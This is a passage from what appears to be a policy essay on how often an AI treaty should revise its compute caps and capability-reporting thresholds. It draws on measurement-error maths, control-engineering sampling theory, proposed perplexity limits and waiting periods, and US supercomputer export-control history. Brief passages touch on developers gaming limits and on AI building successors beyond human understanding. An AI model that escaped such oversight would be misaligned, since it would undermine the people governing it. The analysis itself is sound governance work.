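In the earlier example of two efficiency measurements, e was about 0.7. Real growth takes 2.5 months to match that error if D is 3.6 months, and 4.9 months if D is 7 months. Parties who want growth to be twice the error before they act must wait 5.1 or 9.9 months, respectively. Faster growth shortens the wait because it produces more detectable change in the same time.

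The parties would have to wait much longer to detect growth if they relied on single models. With two independent estimates as imprecise as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, they would need about nine months of growth at the current rate to be confident that the time horizon had risen at all. They could tell sooner from a trend fitted to many models.

The lower bound on the review interval can exceed the upper bound. If k is 1.5, the parties tolerate 0.58 doublings of drift, which takes 2.1 months at the current rate. If the measurement error is 0.7 doublings, drift passes the limit before anyone can reliably detect it, so more frequent sessions would not help. The parties would need better tests, a larger tolerance or an indexing rule.

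### Separating technical updates from political sessions

A treaty can avoid much of this conflict by updating its numbers often and holding political conferences rarely. The International AI Safety Report, which a group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes for governments, has moved in this direction. Its first two full reports came out in January 2025 and February 2026. In between, the experts published shorter updates on capabilities in October and safeguards in November, because they thought the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. At the current growth rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in the year between the full reports and fivefold in the eight and a half months from the first report to the first update.

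The square-root rule supports this division. If a technical update costs a tenth as much as the session in the earlier example, K is 0.5 and the best interval at D = 3.6 is 1.9 months. That is shorter than the 2.5 months growth takes to exceed measurement error, so an update every three months would be about right. If the treaty's political terms go out of date ten times more slowly (D = 36 months) and a full conference costs four times as much as the ordinary session (K = 20), the best interval is 38 months. That is close to the three years in the two later drafts, although these inputs are guesses.

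Velasco and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for the AI summits, with a yearly summit and a smaller technical meeting in between. They acknowledge this could create two tiers of countries. For a treaty this is a serious drawback, because states left out of the technical meetings would still be bound by the numbers those meetings produce.

Updates also have to be hard to block. The experts who write the AI safety report control its content, so no government can veto a finding. The Biological Weapons Convention's working group has to adopt its report by consensus. In 2026, when the group had five working days left after almost four years, CBW Events doubted that many states would pay for four more years of a process that might produce nothing. If a treaty required consensus for every technical update, states would face the political difficulties of a conference several times a year.

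Unlike the AI safety report, however, a treaty's technical body would have a threshold to change. Governments would probably let the body change it only within a set range, which has to cover all the drift expected before the next conference. At the current rate, a three-year interval means the body needs authority to lower a compute cap about 1,000-fold, which few governments would grant. With a yearly conference, it needs authority for only a tenfold change. Governments could accept that much more easily, which may justify meeting more often.

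## Whether a fixed interval can keep up with sudden jumps

The interval calculations so far all assume that the tracked quantity grows smoothly between reviews. In practice, capability rises when developers finish new models, and one of those models might be far better than the trend predicted. If it appears a week after the technical body takes its measurements, the parties will spend the whole interval applying a threshold based on measurements that don't include it.

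People use the word "discontinuity" for three patterns that need different responses. The first is the ordinary step that happens whenever a developer releases a better model. The record stays flat for some weeks, then rises by roughly the growth expected for those weeks, and the drift tolerance already covers this. The second is a change of slope, a lasting rise or fall in the growth rate, which the parties can handle by re-estimating the doubling time. The third is a jump, a sudden rise well above what was expected from the recent trend, which can use up many months of drift tolerance in a day.

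### Why jumps are hard to recognise

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, five points above the previous record. At 14 points a year, that is a little over four months of growth, but some of it was expected given the time since the last record. If that record had stood for two months, the trend would account for 2.3 points and leave an excess of 2.7, or about ten weeks of growth. Measurement error could explain the excess, since Epoch AI's confidence interval for one earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, spans almost seven points, from 151.5 to 158.4.

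Measurement uncertainty also makes it hard to tell whether time horizons have jumped. Extending the trend from Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, gives about eight hours for Opus 4.6. METR's estimate of 12 hours looks like a small jump, but the range of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* includes eight.

The evidence for a change of slope is stronger because it rests on many models. Epoch AI found that growth in the best index score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

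A more recent case is harder to classify. In November 2026, OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but doubts it. However, OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

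When a surprisingly good model appears, nobody can yet tell a one-time jump from the start of a steeper trend, since a single point above the trend line fits both. The parties need to reset the threshold once after a jump, but if the trend is steeper they also need to meet more often. They would be wise to prepare for a steeper trend until the results of several later models show that growth has kept to its old rate.

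### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden advances in the history of technology and measured each by how many years the previous trend would have taken to produce the same progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 trends. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five brought between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 departed from the trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too irregular to show whether this was remarkable.

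Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a sudden jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from around 0.5 to 2 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. In 1945, that figure rose to about 4,500.

Some of the ten look more like changes in the rate of progress. In 1987, a new ceramic conducted electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvin, a higher temperature than any earlier material. Related materials raised the record to about 125 kelvin by 1988, and Grace concludes that the discovery brought a new rate of progress more than a single jump.

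Other jumps were foreseeable. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the quickest passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the transatlantic record until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. Grace argues that people who followed rocket speeds could similarly have predicted the intercontinental missile, which cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from 14 hours to 24 minutes. To help foresee jumps in AI capability, a treaty office could record how far models get in tasks they fail. If a test counts only finished tasks, a model that completes nine of a task's ten steps scores zero, and a small improvement could then look like a jump.

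Grace describes much of the survey's data as at least somewhat unreliable, and the results can also depend heavily on the choice of trend and measure. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the steeper curve that earlier warships had followed. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship was still faster for anything over about 1,400 words.

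The number of jumps is also weak evidence of how common they are. The researchers started from around ninety suggested discontinuities, many of them answers to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). AI Impacts (2015) warns that the project was not a rigorous attempt to estimate their frequency. The project shows that large jumps happen, but treaty drafters can't get a yearly rate from it and have to assume one.

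### How long a jump goes unanswered

Suppose that jumps arrive at random, independently of each other, at an average of one every two years. The chance of at least one jump within a review interval of T months is then:

1 − e^(−T/24)

A jump is equally likely at any point in the interval, so the average wait for the next review is T/2 and the longest is T. The procedural lag (L) adds to this wait. The table assumes L is three months.

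| Review interval | Chance of a jump in one interval | Average delay | Longest delay | Share of time with an outdated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12% | 4.5 months | 6 months | 17% |
| 6 months | 22% | 6 months | 9 months | 22% |
| 12 months | 39% | 9 months | 15 months | 31% |
| 36 months | 78% | 21 months | 39 months | 54% |

The last column shows the share of time that the threshold in force is based on data from before the latest jump. This share is 1 − e^(−L/24) × (1 − e^(−T/24)) / (T/24).

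Shorter review intervals let the parties respond to jumps sooner but don't make jumps rarer. The chance of a jump over two six-month intervals is 39%, the same as over one 12-month interval. Even with continuous review, the three-month lag would leave the threshold outdated 12% of the time. If the parties meet every six months, the threshold is outdated 22% of the time. Meeting every three months with the same lag would lower that to 17%, while keeping the six-month interval and cutting the lag to one month would lower it to 15%.

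The calculation assumes that the timing of jumps is unrelated to the review schedule, which is optimistic. A company that wants to avoid a tighter threshold can hold back a surprisingly capable model until just after the technical body has taken its measurements. The wait for the next measurements is then close to the whole interval, instead of half of it on average.

Even without such scheming, testers record a jump late, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. OpenAI's perplexity figures include an unreleased model, which Cotra and colleagues left out of their fitted lines. Mowshowitz notes a further gap between that model and GPT-6.2, the best released one. If testers first see a model three months after its developer starts using it, the average delay with six-month reviews rises from six months to nine. Irregular releases can also make ordinary progress look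 like a jump. If a company holds back one model and then releases a much better one, outsiders see several months of progress at once.

A faster response can't keep a compute cap within its drift tolerance (k) if a single jump exceeds k. Suppose k is 4 and somebody discovers a training method that needs only an eighth of the compute for the same capability. The cap is then outside its tolerance on the day of the discovery, whether the next review is a month or a year away.

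### What a safety margin buys

The parties can prepare for such a jump by setting the threshold lower than they otherwise would. If they lower a cap by a factor m and want to withstand one jump by a factor J at any time, the longest review interval becomes:

T = D × (log₂ k + log₂ m − log₂ J) − L

With D at 3.6 months, k = 4 and a three-month lag, the interval without allowance for jumps is 4.2 months. An eightfold margin lets the parties keep that interval and still withstand an eightfold jump. They could instead use the margin to lengthen the interval by 10.8 months, but then the margin would no longer protect them from the jump.

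With a smaller margin, protection against jumps shrinks during each interval. If m is 2 in the same example, the cap has room for eightfold growth in total. Ordinary growth has used up a factor of 1.8 by the day a new threshold binds, so the cap can withstand a 4.5-fold jump. By the day before the threshold is replaced, growth has used up a factor of 4, leaving room for only a twofold jump.

A margin restricts lawful developers whether or not a jump comes, but it helps only if one does. An eightfold margin lowers a cap of 10^24 FLOP to 1.25 × 10^23, which about 200 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform in a week. At the current rate of algorithmic progress, the margin sets lawful developers back by 10.8 months. Many start-ups and universities that could train freely under the higher cap would need to stop or seek an exemption.

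Nobody knows how large a margin to choose, either. An eightfold margin is too small for a twentyfold jump, and the first nuclear weapons were more than 2,000 times as powerful as earlier explosives. Margins make most sense for moderate jumps of perhaps two to four times, because covering them uses up only one or two doubling times of progress.

### Acting on events instead of dates

Control engineers have studied whether it is better to correct a system at fixed times or only when it strays too far. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) analyses a quantity that wanders at random around a target. Under periodic sampling, a controller measures and corrects the quantity at regular intervals. Under event-based sampling, the controller acts only when the error reaches a limit, d. To make the comparison fair, Åström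 and Bernhardsson chose d so that both controllers act equally often on average.

In the simplest case, the variance of the error (its average squared size) grows by one unit per unit of time. If a controller resets the error to zero every h units of time, the variance climbs from zero to h between resets and averages h/2. The event-based controller waits d² units of time on average between resets, and the variance is d²/6. If both controllers reset equally often on average, d² equals h and the event-based variance is h/6, a third of the periodic result. A conventional periodic controller applies a steady correction between measurements instead of an instant reset. The error variance is then 3 + √3, or about 4.7, times as high as with event-based sampling, so this controller would have to sample about 4.7 times as often to do equally well.

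Event-based sampling requires constant monitoring, which no treaty body could manage, but frequent checks are nearly as good. Suppose the error reaches the limit about once a year. By Åström and Bernhardsson's formula, checking every month and acting only when the error exceeds the limit gives a variance of about 2.8, compared with 2 for continuous monitoring and 6 for a yearly reset. In a treaty, the technical body would measure drift every month, and the parties would change the threshold only when drift passed an agreed limit.

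The advantage of acting on events would be smaller for AI than these figures suggest. In the engineers' model, the error wanders in both directions, never jumps, and disappears as soon as the controller acts. AI capability mostly rises. If it rose at a perfectly steady rate, it would reach the limit at regular intervals and a calendar would work just as well, so the advantage depends on growth being irregular.

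Reviews triggered by events also shorten the delay in responding to a jump, though they don't prevent the jump. With yearly reviews and a three-month lag, the average delay is nine months. Monthly checks would cut it to three and a half months, three of which are the lag. This shorter delay is why treaties with a regular calendar usually allow emergency sessions.

Later research suggests that the advantage extends beyond the simplest systems. *Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) found that event-based control also performs better in a class of second-order systems, where the speed of change can vary as well as the level. Åström and Bernhardsson themselves found a larger advantage in unstable systems, where errors compound. That result is relevant if AI speeds up AI research.

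### OpenAI's limits on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed replacing a fixed schedule with limits on capability. In OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a well-aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Altman said the limits could increase as people gain confidence in safety measures and as human capabilities grow (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

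OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a yardstick eight days earlier. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens, so a lower figure is better.

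Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most modern AI techniques draw on the intelligence a model gains from being trained to predict a very large amount of text, so progress at prediction should underlie progress at everything else. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a perplexity limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

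A limit on perplexity would handle one kind of jump well. Developers can measure perplexity during a training run, so they could stop an unexpectedly good model at the limit without waiting for a review. The limit would then stay in place for as long as safety research took.

The main objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan calls pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

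A jump could therefore happen without any change in perplexity. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, the 22-point difference is about 19 months of progress, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Lorica adds Anthropic's further objections that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the time to find better ways to train.

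Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models (95% range 35% to 75%). If the same share applied to time horizons, the limit would lengthen their doubling time from 3.6 to 6.9 months. With k = 4 and a three-month lag, the parties would still need a review every 10.8 months. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading companies, especially if a limit left them no other way to improve their models.

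A limit can also lead to a later jump in capability, and long review intervals can make that jump larger. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit stopped them from using them. If the limit rose or a company broke it, capability could quickly catch up with the old trend. If these unused discoveries were enough to double capability every 3.6 months, raising the limit once a year to release them all would increase capability tenfold at once. Raising it every quarter would increase capability by a factor of only 1.8 each time.

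Companies could game the limit as well. Larsen and colleagues describe a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it assigns zero probability to some of the tokens there. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because a delay is useful even if some of the lost progress returns later, and because developers could improve a crude standard over time. They would favour it much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused algorithms.

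### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines American legislation that includes a restriction on how companies use a new model after training it. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to help improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

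Amodei worries that AI may soon be able to build its own successor without human involvement or understanding. Companies have used AI for small parts of this work for years, so a simple ban would be hard to define, whereas a waiting period gives regulators a rule they can apply. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build AI first and AI has great benefits. Anthropic is trying its own 14-day wait. According to Landymore, the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

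This wait suits a treaty because it starts with the new model and not on a fixed date, so a company gains nothing by finishing a model just after a review. If the procedural lag is three months, a 90-day wait gives the parties just enough time to measure the model and put a new threshold into force before the model contributes to a successor. A 60-day wait would end a month too early. Neither wait would undo the first jump, since the model already exists and people could misuse or steal it in the meantime.

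*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates of how much delay the proposal would bring, though their uncertainty is wide.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

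The model uses the generous assumption that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland welcomes the proposal but wants a longer wait, and disagrees with Amodei mostly about how much time safety research needs. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown and, because the American lead is much shorter than that, probably an agreement with China.

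A waiting period also needs a definition of "significantly greater capabilities". If the definition covers only large advances, a company can improve its models in steps too small to trigger the waiting period. A numerical threshold would help, but measurement error would lead to disputes over close cases. With a threshold of five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Fable 5.2 would only just have qualified, and an error as large as the one for Gemini 3 Pro could have put it on either side of the threshold.

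## US computer export limits as a case of six-month reviews

From 1999 to early 2001, the United States reviewed its speed threshold for exported computers about every six months. Companies needed a government licence to sell computers above the threshold to certain countries. Ordinary computers kept exceeding it, so President Clinton scheduled regular revisions. This is a close precedent for frequent reviews of an AI threshold, and government auditors examined it repeatedly.

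### How the limits worked

Fast computers help militaries design aircraft, break codes and simulate nuclear explosions. The Commerce Department used a formula to rate each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). MTOPS measures speed, unlike training compute, which counts total operations. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), exporters needed a licence for computers rated above 195 MTOPS in 1992 and above 1,500 MTOPS from 1994.

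In January 1996, the department sorted other countries into four tiers. Close allies in tier 1 could buy any computer without a licence, while countries in tier 4, such as Iran and Libya, could buy almost none. Most of the controversy concerned tier 3, some 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Without a licence, civilian buyers there could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS, and military buyers could buy computers of up to 2,000 MTOPS.

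The government then left these limits unchanged for three and a half years. By October 1999, a server with eight of Intel's Pentium III Xeon chips reached 8,983 MTOPS, and a single Motorola chip reached 2,469. Both figures come from *Export Controls* (1999) by GAO (now called the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

On 1 July 1999, President Clinton announced higher limits on computer exports and told advisers to recommend updates every six months. Clinton (1999) explained in *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors* that the computers about to exceed the 1996 limits were common business machines. American and foreign companies expected to sell five million of them the following year.

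An indexing rule could have partly automated these revisions, but the Defense Department refused to accept one, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. Officials therefore had to agree on each new limit. John Podesta, the White House chief of staff, hoped eventually to replace these "ad hoc judgments" with controls that accounted for which products had become too common to restrict.

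### Five increases in thirty months

The table shows the limits for tier 3, using the dates and figures in the department's published rules.

| Announced | Civilian limit (MTOPS) | Increase | Civilian limit in force | Military limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | – | 25 January 1996 | 2,000 |
| 1 July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times | 3 August 1999 | 6,500 from 23 January 2000 |
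| 1 February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times | 10 March 2000 | 12,500 from 14 August 2000 |
| 3 August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times | 13 October 2000 | Same as civilian |
| 10 January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times | 19 January 2001 | Same as civilian |
| 2 January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times | 3 March 2002 | Same as civilian |

After July 1999, the announcements came seven, six, five and then 12 months apart. Officials also set limits with future machines in mind. The July 1999 limits of 6,500 and 12,300 MTOPS roughly matched servers with four and eight Pentium chips that Intel expected to be on the market a year later. For tier 2, a group of lower-risk countries, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) gave 32,000 to 36,000 MTOPS as the expected limit after the next review, and officials then chose 33,000.

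The August 2000 revision merged the civilian and military limits. Officials had kept them separate because they thought buyers could obtain or assemble four-processor machines more easily than eight-processor ones. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), better chips, circuit boards and operating systems had removed that difference.

The largest increase came five months later. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) justified it partly by citing clustering, in which users link many ordinary computers to work as one.

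Between July 1999 and January 2002, the civilian limit rose from 12,300 to 190,000 MTOPS. This 15.4-fold increase equals 3.95 doublings in 30 months, or one every 7.6 months on average.

Chips improved more slowly. The Arms Control Association put a Pentium III desktop computer at about 1,300 MTOPS in mid-1999, while Intel's Itanium server chip reached 6,500 by January 2002, a doubling every 13 months. New desktop computers in 2004 ranged from 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so desktop speed had doubled every 19 to 27 months since 1999.

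The limit grew faster than chip speeds because officials began to allow for bigger machines. The 1999 limit equalled the speed of about nine Pentium III chips, and the 2002 limit equalled that of about 29 Itaniums. Faster chips account for a factor of five in the limit's growth, and larger machines for a factor of three. An office that estimated the technology's doubling time from past limits would have been badly wrong. Its estimate would also have depended on the starting year, and would have been 15 months if it had started from 1996 instead of 1999.

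### The waiting period

Congress slowed some of these changes. In November 1997, after learning that American supercomputers had reached military research sites in Russia and China, it passed the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce or one of three other departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. To raise the notification level, the president had to send Congress a written justification and then wait 180 days.

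The administration tied the military licence limit to the notification level, but the civilian limit could rise without the wait. In August 1999, a Chinese company could therefore buy a 12,300-MTOPS computer without a licence as long as no department objected. Until 23 January 2000, the seller still had to give notice of any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, even one with a single Motorola chip.

The waiting period was as long as the review interval, so the government announced new levels before earlier ones took effect. Clinton announced a level of 28,000 MTOPS on 3 August 2000, eleven days before the previous level, 12,500, took effect. The 28,000 notification level applied from 26 February 2001, and 85,000 replaced it 22 days later.

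With a six-month lag on top of a six-month review interval, a threshold could rest on year-old data. Chips became 1.9 times as fast in a year, whereas AI time horizons now grow tenfold a year. The same delay that only inconvenienced computer exporters would therefore make an AI threshold useless.

In July 1999, Clinton asked Congress to cut the wait to one month. He repeated the request in *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors* (Clinton, 2000) and brought the next review forward to April because technology was changing ever faster. Congress compromised in October 2000 by reducing the wait to 60 days, although moving a country out of tier 3 still took 120. In January 2001, Clinton advised the incoming administration to seek repeal of the act's computer provisions. The House rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

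The shorter wait gave GAO less time to audit a change before it took effect. GAO published its audit of the July 1999 changes that November, during the 180-day wait, so Congress could read it before the military limit rose. After the wait was cut to 60 days, GAO's audit of the 2002 increase came out five months after the new limit took effect. The longer wait had given Congress a chance to intervene in 1999, but Congress let the change through despite the audit.

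### What the auditors found

The 1998 act required the president to tell Congress how available the newly permitted computers were abroad, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO found the president's justifications incomplete each time it checked.

In 1999, the administration addressed availability and military uses but not the effect on security. Instead, it explained why a strong computer industry was good for the country. Officials had concluded that militaries used computers of every speed, so no limit could rule out military use. They set the limits according to which machines were too widespread to control. They conceded that submarine detection, radar and advanced aircraft design would otherwise have justified controls in the new range. GAO could not judge whether the new limits were right because officials had not defined their key terms.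 McLoughlin and Fergusson note that neither "widely available" nor "controllable" was defined in law.

In June 1998, the Energy Department studied how much fast computers would help other countries' nuclear weapons programmes. It found that this depended on the complexity of the weapon and on whether the country had good data from earlier tests. The president's report did not cite this study. The Energy Department and the Central Intelligence Agency began another study in the spring of 1999 but had not finished it by November. Market data was much easier to use in a six-month review, because chip makers could supply a list of forthcoming products whenever officials asked.

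Clustering then weakened the case for the limits themselves. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from uncontrolled parts, two and a half times the limit then in force. GAO called the system ineffective. It recommended that Commerce convene experts to find a better one and that Defense determine what countermeasures the country needed. The agencies generally accepted the findings, but Commerce and Defense said they were already reviewing these matters. GAO asked for documents about those reviews and received none.

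The 2002 increase had the weakest evidence. It began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. To justify raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, the administration told Congress that servers with 32 Itanium chips would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten companies for its report *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was producing such a server. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter. Commerce had not formally studied foreign supply because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally.

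Commerce replied that it had done a thorough review, including a market analysis, but did not provide the analysis when GAO asked. The State Department accepted several of the criticisms but argued that the limits could no longer work because any country could link smaller computers together.

The best defence of the whole policy is the State Department's argument that a licence rule does little good if the buyer can assemble an equivalent machine from parts sold in any shop. But a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had concluded that clusters were not equivalent to single high-performance computers. Experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had also told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build. The administration could have weighed this evidence openly, but its report to Congress did not mention clustering as a reason for the 2002 increase.

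### A new measure and a slower schedule

The reviews had no fixed schedule after Clinton left office. The department had repeated the six-month commitment in its rule in the Federal Register (2000), the government's journal of new regulations, and again in January 2001, but left it out of the rule for the 190,000-MTOPS limit in the Federal Register (2002). The commitment had come from a presidential instruction, which a new administration could stop following. President Bush then left the limit unchanged for four years, until February 2006.

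The long gap did less harm than the growth in chip speed might suggest, because the 2002 limit was so high. In 2004 it was still 16 to 32 times the speed of a new desktop computer, whereas the 1999 limit had been about nine times the speed of a Pentium III machine. Officials had set the 2002 limit for servers that hardly existed yet, which gave them several years before they would need to raise it.

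The measure itself aged worse. MTOPS counted short, simple operations that cheap multimedia chips performed well, so it could overstate a machine's value for scientific work by a factor of two. It also did not distinguish ordinary clusters from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and which officials considered more useful for weapons research. GAO called MTOPS outdated in 2000. Commerce convened the experts in 2004, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the measure that April.

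The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts high-precision operations in trillions per second. It multiplies the count by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others to give a result in Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT). Officials set the limit at 0.75 WT. An ordinary computer reaches it at 2.5 trillion operations per second (0.75/0.3), and a vector computer at 0.83 trillion (0.75/0.9). Two machines with the same raw speed could therefore fall on different sides of the limit, which MTOPS had not allowed.

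While rewriting the rules, officials found that a section on processing licence applications still referred to computers of 500 MTOPS. The main control level had passed that figure in 1998, and officials had overlooked the reference at every revision since.

The government adopted a better formula but did not justify its new limit any better. GAO's auditors could not establish why officials had chosen 0.75 WT over the other limits they considered (*President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold*, 2006). Since 2002, the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers on extensive conditions. Under the new limit, companies could export all but one of those models to countries such as China without a licence or conditions.

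Commerce answered that several departments had spent two years on the review and checked their data against a respected public list of supercomputers. Defense said that there were too many military applications, and computing changed too fast, for anyone to assess them all. It added that computers last only three to six years, so many already exported were becoming obsolete. GAO replied that a machine the United States no longer wants may still be useful to another country's military. Defense was probably right that a complete list was impractical, but it could have studied a few dangerous uses in depth. Its own officials told GAO that such a study would be more useful to Congress, yet the president's report did not include one.

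Later increases followed decisions of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls by consensus. In December 2009, its members agreed to raise the computer limit, but the president did not send the required report to Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The process was faster after the 2011 meeting. The report went to Congress in March 2012, and the Federal Register published the rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012), in July. After the 2015 meeting, Congress received the report in June 2016, according to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

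### What carries over to an AI treaty

A technical threshold can clearly be changed every six months, since the Clinton administration announced four changes in about 18 months. But the administration needed agreement only among its own departments, and it could raise the civilian limit without asking Congress. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a better guide to how fast many governments can move. In March 2000, the American limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 was about three times the control level that the group had agreed. Two years later, it was nearly seven times the group's level, which was only 28,000 MTOPS (Federal Register, 2002), a figure the United States had adopted for tier 3 about 17 months earlier. State Department officials told GAO that the American decision to act alone in 2002 might make other agreements harder to reach.

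Frequent reviews kept the export limits close to what companies were selling, or expected to sell, but did not establish which computers were dangerous. An AI treaty could have the same problem. Its technical body would quickly learn how much compute the latest models used, but a careful study of whether those models help people build weapons might take longer than the review interval. Delegations under pressure to agree on a limit would then be tempted to base it on the compute figures.

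Clustering is less likely to cause the same problem for an AI treaty. American officials limited the speed of each machine, so buyers could get around the rule by linking several. The AI treaty drafts limit training compute whether a developer uses one large data centre or many small ones, though a treaty body would still have to find the small ones.

The most important difference is the direction of change. From 1996 onwards, every revision of the general limit for tier 3 loosened the rule. The export limits resembled a reporting threshold for AI in this respect. When the government was slow to raise the limit, computer companies lost sales and lobbied for a review. A cap on AI training has to come down instead, so a missed review gives developers more freedom, and neither they nor the companies that kept the American reviews going would have reason to press for one.

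## Writing the review clause and testing it on past data

An AI treaty should set its review dates by rule, because the companies that a cap restrains have no reason to ask for a review. A hypothetical treaty shows how a drafter can derive such a rule from growth rates.

This treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires developers to report any model with a time horizon above eight hours. The compute cap has to fall over time, and the reporting threshold has to rise.

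| Input | Cap on training runs | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity tracked | Algorithmic efficiency | Time horizon |
| Doubling time (D) | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Range of D | 2.1 to 12 months | 3 to 7 months |
| Drift tolerance (k) | 4 | 10 |
| Procedural lag (L) | 3 months | 3 months |
| Cost of a session | 5 months | 5 months |

The fast end of the range for time horizons comes from *METR time horizons now 10x year*, which estimates a doubling time of 3 months for models released in 2025 and 4 months for 2024 and 2025 models combined. The slow end is METR's original estimate. The drift tolerances and the burden of a session are assumptions. A burden of five months means the parties would let a threshold stay one doubling out of date for five months to avoid one more session.

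A three-month lag is tight but realistic. METR (2026) completed its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, 47 days later. If measurements take that long to reach the parties, the parties have about two weeks to agree on a new threshold while still giving developers a month's notice.

### From growth rates to a six-month interval

The table shows the interval, in months, that each step of the calculation gives.

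| Step | Cap | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Time for drift to reach k | 7.2 | 12 |
| Longest interval after subtracting the lag | 4.2 | 9 |
| The same, with the fastest growth | 1.2 | 7 |
| The same, with the slowest growth | 21 | 20 |
| Best interval by the square-root rule | 6 | 6 |
| Shortest interval that lets one review finish before the next | 3 | 3 |

A six-month review interval is short enough for the reporting duty, even at the fastest growth rate. The cap needs a review every 4.2 months at the expected growth rate. If efficiency doubles every 2.1 months, no workable interval is short enough for the cap. Even with a review every three months, drift would reach 7 before each new cap took effect.

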